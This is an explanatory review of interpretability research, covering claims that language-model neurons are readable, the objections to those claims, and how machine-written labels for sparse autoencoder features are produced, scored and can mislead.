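Cammarata says the 90% depends on "what you view as 'one thing'" and on the threshold for weak activations. One of his neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this kind of growth recursive generalization and treats the additions as offshoots of one job, but someone else might count two. The threshold matters for neurons like the one for the Titanic, which also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of that neuron's seemingly unrelated activity turned out to come before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at earlier text.

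Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Its main product, according to the investor research service Contrary Research, is Ember, a hosted tool for controlling a model's features. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire benefits if people believe that models are readable. It has less obvious reason to prefer neurons, since it built Ember on sparse autoencoders.

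In November Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, many small networks called experts replace the single MLP in a layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass through the model. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd.

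They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct functions. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for "Tornado". Tigges and colleagues classify neurons first by these functions and second by the similarity of the texts that activate them, because they accept that a neuron can seem to have one meaning or several depending on how people define a concept. They also acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

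Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back into the model repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be repaired.
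- A model wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most demanding, because a vague description would not restore the model's predictions. The 95% result is less impressive, because random passages rarely mention Colorado and a description can pass without distinguishing Colorado from Utah. Machine-written labels can also score well even on untrained networks. All three tests are most informative about strong activations, where the descriptions work best.

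Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford University reached a similar conclusion about circuits, without claiming that most neurons are readable. They tested how many units are needed to reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs when every other unit is held at its average value. About 200 neurons gave near-perfect results, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because of where and how researchers measured neurons. They had measured the MLP's output, where each neuron's contribution is already mixed with the others. Measuring neurons before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap with features.

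#### The objections

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes the sparsity result. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. At a minute per neuron, reading 286,000 descriptions would take almost 200 days without a break, for one token. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons are consistent with this, because they reproduce one grammatical choice, not everything the model predicts.

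The share of neurons kept also depends on how they are counted. One shared expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that including this expert raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% with a different ranking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. This has not been tested in Goodfire's model, and a promised study of the 90% claim has not yet appeared.

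Other critics doubt how much follows from readable neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly, and objects that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Hilton's number and the 90% can both be right, since a person could know what every neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata himself says that his result is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

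testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but recalls why people wanted interpretability in the first place: to explain problematic behaviour in unexpected situations and to anticipate it. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail on exactly those inputs.

Researchers outside Goodfire have also found support for neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't show that each neuron has only one job. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong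 usually requires changing many neurons.

One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs, but its output has a single function, which is to add "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. An automated description of the inputs does not mention John. The same activations support both readings, but a tool that shows only activating examples would lead its users to conclude that the neuron has two unrelated functions.

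Neurons may also be the right unit in only part of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress many features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. Linsefors doesn't expect this in MLP neurons, because the interference would create too much noise. If so, reading the residual stream will still require something like a sparse autoencoder and the choices that come with it.

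### Fewer choices, not none

Anyone who runs the same model on the same prompt should get nearly the same activation for a given neuron. With a learned feature, that holds only for people who use the same dictionary, and another dictionary may not contain the feature. A neuron therefore depends less on researchers' choices than a feature does, and a feature depends less on them than its label does. But anyone building a tool to display neurons still has to decide which texts to run, where to cut off weak activations, whether to separate positive from negative ones, and whether to show what activates a neuron or what it adds to the output.

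A display that involves fewer choices is not always more useful. A dictionary might isolate a concept that the model spreads over hundreds of neurons, and a fitted helix might reveal an order that neither neurons nor features make obvious. Readers need to know whether a finding would hold up under different choices. One way to check is to train a second dictionary with a new seed, though a feature that fails to recur may still describe something real that the second dictionary has divided differently. The Dallas example passed a harder test of this kind when Arora and colleagues found the state and capital steps again in the neurons of another model.

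## How are feature labels written and scored by machine?

A dictionary can contain far more features than people could read. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model. Language models therefore write most feature labels and usually check them too.

### From activating examples to a label

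Automated labelling goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a label. To score the label, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the label alone. OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. About one label in 300 scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found frequent errors even among the most confident labels.

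*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons and made it efficient enough to label millions of them. In its tests, labels for features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons, though these tests predate the 2026 work on readable neurons.

The software runs a model over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marks the words where the feature is active and notes how strongly. Llama 3.1 70B reads the excerpts and writes a label. A scoring model then receives the label and new excerpts, without the activations, and predicts where the feature is active. The software compares these predictions with the true activations to score the label. For example, one feature was active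 on "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression", and its label describes words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

The choice of text affects which features get a label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the sample. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, that share fell to 1%. Short excerpts also make it hard to label a feature that depends on something several paragraphs earlier in the text.

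### Simulation and detection

In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the scoring model predicts how strongly the feature will be active on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) ÷ √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Suppose the label is "going back to an earlier place or state", and the feature's activations on the words "They will return in spring" are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 would give a correlation of 0.97. If the scoring model put the 10 on "spring" instead, the correlation would be −0.32.

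Detection scoring asks only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage, so both of those predictions would count as correct. Researchers can report the result as precision, the share of passages predicted to be active that really are, and recall, the share of active passages that the scoring model finds. Here is an invented test of the same label on ten passages:

| Passage | Feature | Prediction |
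|---|---|---|
| They will return in spring | active | active |
| The army had to retreat | active | active |
| Let's circle back to that point | active | active |
| Prices reverted to their average | active | active |
| A linear regression of height on age | active | inactive |
| He restored the old chair | inactive | active |
| Undo the last three edits | inactive | active |
| Frozen peas and a loaf of bread | inactive | inactive |
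| The choir sang for an hour | inactive | inactive |
| Bring a coat and an umbrella | inactive | inactive |

The scoring model predicts "active" six times and is right four times. It finds four of the five active passages.

precision = 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67

recall = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80

It classifies seven of the ten passages correctly. SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, uses this share of correct classifications as its interpretability score, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). The reader can learn more about what is wrong with a label from its precision and recall. The narrow label "the word *return*" would have a precision of 1 here but a recall of only 0.2, while "English text" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

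These numbers depend on the mix of passages. Paulo and colleagues test each label on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, but a typical feature is active on fewer than one passage in 10,000. Even a low rate of false alarms would reduce precision sharply in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well a label fitted text on which the feature was active. That check does not cover passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

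Paulo and colleagues also tried fuzzing, a method between simulation and detection in which the software highlights some words and the scoring model judges whether those words activate the feature. They compared each method's scores with people's ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing had the highest correlation with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

Detection's main advantage is its price. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama costs about $590 by detection and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation. Writing labels costs about $200 for a million features, so by these estimates even detection costs almost 30 times as much per feature as writing the label. Some labels are published without being checked. Neuronpedia, for example, labels one Gemma-2-2B feature "trees" based on its strongest activations and displays "No Scores" beside the label.

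Available scores tend to be moderate. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, similar to the results of Paulo and colleagues. With a typical label, the scoring model is wrong about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if it guessed on a balanced test.

### Which examples should the labelling model see?

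Early labels were based mainly on the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues used more than 500 features to compare this approach with sampling from the whole range of activations. Labels written from the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out inactive passages, but often missed weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range covered more and scored higher on average, though some were too broad to be useful. If researchers also test a label only on the strongest examples, they won't notice the weaker activations it misses.

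Sampling at random from the whole range yields mostly weak activations, because they greatly outnumber strong ones. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, sort activations into 20 bins by strength and give each activation a weight of 1/n^0.9, where n is the number in its bin. A bin's total weight is then n^0.1, so a bin with a thousand times as many activations as another is only about twice as likely to supply an example.

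Researchers can also have the scoring model predict how strongly a feature activates. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model writes a label of at most 20 words from ten documents that span the range of activation strengths. It then predicts which band of activation strength each of 50 documents came from. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bands.

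### Labels for what a feature does

All these labels describe what activates a feature. Such a description can miss what a unit does, as with the neuron that adds "John" to Llama's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) labels features by their effect on the output, using two methods. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each possible next token. A language model then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange instead sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, then lists the tokens whose scores change most.

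Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels against both a feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they steered the feature while the model under study wrote text, then did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick the text that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels based on activating examples usually did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs usually did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results.

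They also read both labels for 100 features. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output-based label was a more general version of the other. For another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 13 they had no clear relationship. One feature, for instance, is active on sentences about business and competition, and it makes words about war more likely. Someone who sees both labels can guess that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

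In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) write three descriptions for each feature, covering what activates it, what it promotes and how the two are connected. The input and output meanings differed for 70.7% of the features that had reliable descriptions of both. This is broadly in line with the 59 out of 100 that Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not class as similar. A tool that shows one short label per feature will therefore often describe only what activates the feature or only what it promotes.

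An input label can also score low because the feature is easier to describe by its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly better output labels on average.

### Labels from weights

VocabProj requires no activating examples, because it uses only the model's weights and the feature's direction. WeightLens, a method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, does something similar for the input side of transcoder features. It compares the direction a feature reads with the vector that represents each token at the model's input, and keeps the tokens that stand out strongly from the rest. It adds tokens from the labels of earlier features that connect strongly to this one, then runs each candidate through the model and discards any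 that fail to activate the feature. The remaining tokens make up the label, without a language model having to interpret them.

WeightLens works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It found a label for 58.8% of the features it examined in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Labels written from activating examples also scored worse on the features WeightLens failed to label, so many of these features may simply be hard to describe.

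Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, check whether the ten tokens a feature most promotes belong together, as "frozen", "freezer" and "ice" do. About a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models passed. That share depends on where Liu and Deng set their thresholds, so it doesn't show how many features are meaningful. In a more informative test, they switched off features that had passed and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, the change was larger than for a comparable feature that had failed. These token lists therefore describe something the features cause, which a label based on activating examples cannot establish by itself.

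Weights can also help find prompts that activate features that never activate in a text sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 such "dead" features in Gemma-2-2B, using the features' VocabProj and TokenChange results. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those from MLP layers.

### Trying to prove a label wrong

A label can be too broad, fitting some passages that don't activate the feature, or too narrow, missing some that do. Researchers can look for either fault by writing new passages. In 2023, OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples and revise its labels after seeing the activations.

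*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a loop. GPT-5 reads ten activating examples and proposes four labels. For each label, it writes a passage that should activate the feature, and the software measures whether the feature activates. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the label, or tries another passage. One feature in Qwen3-4B was labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so the loop narrowed the label to "can't".

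New passages written from SAGE's labels activated the features more reliably than passages written from Neuronpedia-style labels. In one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the score on this test rose from 0.12 to 0.67. SAGE's advantage was smaller at predicting activations on existing text, at most 0.04 in any Qwen3-4B layer, unsurprisingly, since SAGE refines its labels on newly written passages. Each comparison used only ten features per layer.

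Passages that fit a label can show that it is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. Liu and colleagues therefore add near misses, which fall just outside the label and should leave the feature inactive. If A is the share of fitting passages that activate the feature and B is the share of near misses that do not, their score is

S = 2AB ÷ (A + B)

A label with A = 1 and B = 0.2 scores only 0.33, because the harmonic mean is low unless both numbers are high. On 100 features, the system scored 91.4% and SAGE scored 78.3%, but the system had an advantage because it used the same score to revise its labels.

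Other researchers vary where the counterexamples come from. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, which makes it harder for an overly broad label to pass. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests supposed "reasoning" features by having a language model write text that contains no reasoning but might activate the feature, and reword passages of reasoning so that they might not.

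Counterexamples to a label are easier to find when the label is precise. *Semantic Regexes* (2026) replaces prose with a structured language for describing patterns, and its labels are about as accurate as prose ones.

### Scoring a feature without a label

Detection and simulation scores measure a feature and its label together. A low score might mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the labelling model described it badly or that the scoring model applied the description incorrectly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that the prompts and settings used to write labels can also change the score. They question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a short description. They call a feature interpretable if people can intuitively tell the passages that activate it from those that don't.

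In their main test, a judge, either a person or a language model, sees five excerpts with some words highlighted and has to pick out the intruder. Four of the excerpts activate the feature at a similar strength, and the intruder activates other features but not this one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The score is the judge's accuracy over many such sets, including sets with weak activations.

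Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs but were usually lower.

Detection scores correlated with the human results at only 0.50, and fuzzing scores at 0.69. This fits the argument that labels confuse the measurement, but detection is also a different task, so the result does not isolate the effect of the labels. The human judges were the researchers who designed the test, and 56 features is a small sample. Judges may also form their own labels mentally, so removing the written description may not remove interpretation from the test.

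A version without a judge takes less compute. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software checks whether activating passages are more similar to each other than to inactive ones. These scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human results. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model gives too little weight to the highlighted words.

The result of an intruder test can depend on its settings. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used the test on a model that predicts protein structure, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. On features known to detect a single amino acid, Claude's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.97 when they let it write up to 512 tokens instead of 16. Across 141 features, however, a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids did slightly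 better than Claude. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. They had instructed Claude to start from the amino acids, which may partly explain the similar results. Either way, a pass showed that the examples shared an obvious property, but gave little evidence that Claude had recognised anything about the protein's function.

A feature that passes still has no label. Jedryszek and Crook had Claude write labels in a separate step and checked them against a database of known protein features. Claude named the right amino acid for all 17 features. Its claims about where in a protein each feature was active, such as at a site that binds zinc, matched the database in 11 of the 16 cases they could test.

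## How do machine-written labels mislead?

A feature label can fit the passages it came from and score well, yet still give readers a false belief about the model. Sometimes the labelling model has described the feature badly, and a better label would solve the problem. Rewording won't help if the feature has no clear pattern or misses much of the concept it seems to represent. A flawed test can also give a poor label a high score. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a tool shows only a few words beside each feature.

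### One label for many features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted repeated labels in a public set of 722 features from Gemma-2-2B and the small research model Pythia 70M. People wrote the labels and used only 235 different ones. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features, at 18 places in the two models.

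McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one feature from N = 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If nₐ features carry label a, reading a feature's label supplies on average

I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ ÷ N) · log₂ nₐ

bits, where the sum runs over the different labels. For this set the result is 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven equally likely features. The people who wrote the labels knew that they left things out, and they added notes to 70 features. The notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing and code, and several languages. A tool that displays only the label drops these distinctions.

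Detection scoring cannot reveal the problem, because it tests a label against one feature at a time. The label "plural nouns" could predict the activity of each of the 101 features well. McCann proposes, but has not run, a test that also uses each feature's neighbours, meaning other features active on much of the same text. The test would give a judge model one passage that activates only the feature and another that activates only the neighbour, and the judge would pick the passage that fits the label better. If the label fits both equally, the judge would pick the feature's passage about half the time. With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, the test would take roughly 32 times as much computation as detection.

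The 82% figure probably doesn't carry over to other dictionaries, because many of the Gemma features came from one conceptual area and the labels averaged only three words. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often. But they tend to be longer, so exact repeats may be rarer, even if two differently worded labels are equally vague. Some of the 101 features may also represent the same concept at successive layers, in which case they ought to share a label. A tool could show how many other features have the same or nearly the same label and link to them, so that readers can tell when "the model uses a plural-noun feature" could refer to any of a hundred features.

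### The "AI self-disclaimer" feature

A label also depends on what the labeller sees. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined one feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using several kinds of evidence. They asked the model 20 questions that invite introspection, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones on topics such as recipes and car repair, and collected 100 answers to each. They then looked for features that were more active on answers to the introspective questions. The answers that activated the examined feature most strongly typically opened with "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but", so its working label was "AI self-disclaimer".

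Someone who read that label would expect the model to write fewer disclaimers with the feature turned down, and at least as many with it turned up. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this by steering. At every token they changed the model's activations h to

h′ = h + c · d

where d is the feature's direction, with length 1, and c is the strength. For comparison, h had an average length of about 1,577. They asked eight questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 answers at each strength. The last column gives the share of answers with varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase.

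| Strength c | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers without heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3% | 29% |
| −500 | 73% | 90% |
| 0 | 88% | 93% |
| +500 | 34% | 13% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0% |

Turning the feature down reduced disclaimers, as expected, but so did turning it up. At +500, the model wrote like a philosopher and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Introspective terms rose from 0.6 to 15 per 100 words.

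Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then had Claude Opus 4.7 label the feature again from different sets of answers. They gave it the same instructions each time and didn't tell it where the answers came from.

| What the labeller saw | Label |
|---|---|
| Introspective answers that activate the feature most (original label) | "AI self-disclaimer" |
| Four of these answers, first blind labeller | "introspective self-reflection on personal thoughts, growth, and purpose" |
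| The same four answers, second blind labeller | "introspective reflection on personal thoughts, growth, and life's meaning" |
| Four introspective answers without the usual philosophical vocabulary | "first-person introspective reflection on thoughts, feelings, and self-improvement" |
| Twelve answers steered at +500, two blind labellers | "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic" (both) |

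The label was unstable even before steering. Two blind labellers saw the strongest examples, and neither mentioned disclaimers, although half of those answers opened with one. After seeing the steered answers, both labellers gave the same new description, word for word.

Part of that last change comes from the choice of prompts. The steered set included answers about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres, while the unsteered sets contained only introspective answers, so only the steered set could show a labeller that the style spread to any topic. Still, the model does not normally write about soup this way, so steering revealed an effect that the original examples could not. A label based on a wide range of ordinary text might have revealed it too, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not test that.

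The strength of the steering raises a more serious doubt. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers to the identity questions were free of heavy repetition. Across all features, the largest difference in average activation between introspective and practical answers was about 32. Activation on single tokens can be higher than the average, but +500 is probably well beyond the feature's usual range. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the direction can do under strong steering than of its everyday role.

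A feature in Gemma-2-2B with a similar label gave cleaner results. At a strength of −200, the share of answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, and 89% of the answers had no heavy repetition. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, as a reader would expect from the label. The label was incomplete rather than wrong, because it did not mention the "we" voice.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features with 12,000 generated texts, and the only feature their rule flagged was producing repetitive junk. The rule also missed the disclaimer feature, so the screen doesn't show that such cases are rare. They also steered a feature for people creating art, and the model's use of philosophical words rose with steering strength over almost the whole range, with little loss of coherence.

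Labels can also fail to show what features do together. Suppressing the disclaimer feature along with two others, labelled for philosophy of mind and wonder at the cosmos, filled some recipes and repair instructions with invented codes, an effect that none of the three labels suggests. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the model equally far in random directions. Suppressing any one of the three features at the same strength left the practical answers intact. When the researchers used the philosophy feature alone to push the model as far as all three had together, they found the codes in 1 of 90 answers. The combination therefore seems to matter, though the samples are small.

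The label is mainly at fault here because it summarised too narrow a set of texts. A tool could state the evidence behind each label ("from the strongest activations on introspective answers") and show what the model writes with the feature turned up and down by different amounts. It should include the incoherent samples, because the minority of fluent samples at +500 make the effect look much cleaner than it was when shown on their own.

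### Features that miss what their labels name

A label can describe a feature's activating examples well and still mislead, because the feature may be inactive on other text that fits the label. Suppose every passage that activates a feature is a harmful request. A reader who sees the label "harmful requests" will assume that the feature is active on harmful requests in general. The activating examples can't establish this, because they exclude any harmful requests that didn't activate the feature.

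In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often this assumption fails. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples, had it write ten similar passages, and measured sensitivity as the share that activated the feature. They left labels out of the prompt so that a bad label could not make a feature look unreliable. In early trials, adding a machine-written label made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

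They applied the method to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of the features they tested, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Most high-scoring features were therefore fairly reliable, but a user could not pick out the exceptions from the score. Across all the features tested, the correlation between score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

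Some passages might have failed to activate a feature because GPT-4.1-mini imitated its activating examples poorly. To check, people compared new passages with those examples without knowing whether each passage had activated the feature. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate it "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. A feature may still track something narrower that neither people nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed, and a more precise label might describe it correctly. But anyone who relies on the existing label will draw the wrong conclusion when the feature is inactive.

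Suppose a monitor relies on a "harmful requests" feature that never activates on harmless messages, and 10% of messages are harmful. If the feature's sensitivity is 0.9, a message that leaves it inactive has about a 1% chance of being harmful. If its sensitivity is 0.2, the chance is about 8%, barely below the 10% base rate.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Absorption is one known cause, though sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption. Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that need long context, which removed about four-fifths of the features they sampled from the million-feature dictionary, so their averages describe the more common and simpler features.

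Changing a feature's label doesn't make the feature activate on cases it misses. A tool could print the feature's sensitivity next to the label, for example "active on 4 of 10 similar passages", so that readers don't treat inactivity as evidence that the concept is absent.

### When a high score shows little

Researchers also use average label scores to judge whole dictionaries. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a dictionary can get a high average even when the model has learned nothing. The team trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with highlighted words.

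In the larger models, labels for copies with random weights scored about as well as labels for the trained models. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random input vector every time it occurred, and the resulting labels scored near chance. This suggests that labels for the random copies scored well because a network with random weights still receives the same vector whenever the same word appears, so one of its features can detect that word. For example, one feature from an untrained model was active on "papers", and its label named the word. Such a label can be accurate without describing anything the model learned.

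Other labels described a concept when the feature responded to a word. A feature in a network with random weights was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its label described nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". Such a network has not learned about authority, so the labelling model must have added the idea. The label was wrong even though the feature was simple and consistent. A reader who saw the three examples next to the label would notice the error at once.

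Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores concealed. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different words:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word i in its top examples. H is 0 if everything falls on one word and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models H rose in later layers, while in random ones it stayed low. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and still had accurate labels.

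Heap and colleagues criticise average scores, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Their result has exceptions. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. It would help if a display included a warning when a feature responds to only one word. For a whole dictionary, it would help to show the average score that the same procedure produces on a randomised copy of the model.

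All of this takes for granted that a score measures how much the label helps. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked how well a rule could do without the label. Chen used stored fuzzing results from Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 features. The measure was balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ · (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

Neuronpedia cuts its activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token 91% of the time. The rule "accept the passage if the ninth token is highlighted" doesn't use the label, yet it scored 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. Language models given the label averaged 0.838.

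Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it highlighted, so Chen had to reconstruct them from what was probably the software's code. If the highlights on inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the models would no longer be clear. A second rule avoids this uncertainty because it uses only the number of highlighted tokens. Inactive passages averaged 3.6 highlighted tokens and active ones 1.9, and this rule scored 0.969.

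Chen found other flaws of this kind. OpenAI's 2023 test files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. A rule that predicted activity throughout those five passages correlated with the true activations at 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. The default settings of *delphi*, a widely used public package for labelling features, took 10 of each feature's 50 test examples from the set shown to the labelling model.

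The shortcuts were available, but there is little sign that the language models used them. The ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer in only 16 cases for each model, and the models usually got those cases right. They tended to score higher on features where the counting rule also worked well, so it remains unclear whether they used that rule. GPT-4 had no access to the order of OpenAI's passages, so it could not have used it.

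Chen also tested whether the flaw changes which features look best, using Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed set of answers. On 49 features, Jev's average correlation with the true activations fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on new ones that Chen had cut at random positions. The features' order stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets. The two sets of passages also differed in length and in their mix of active and inactive text, so the position of the peak may not explain the whole drop. On the new passages, giving Jev labels from the wrong features reduced its correlation to 0.013, so the correct labels did carry information.

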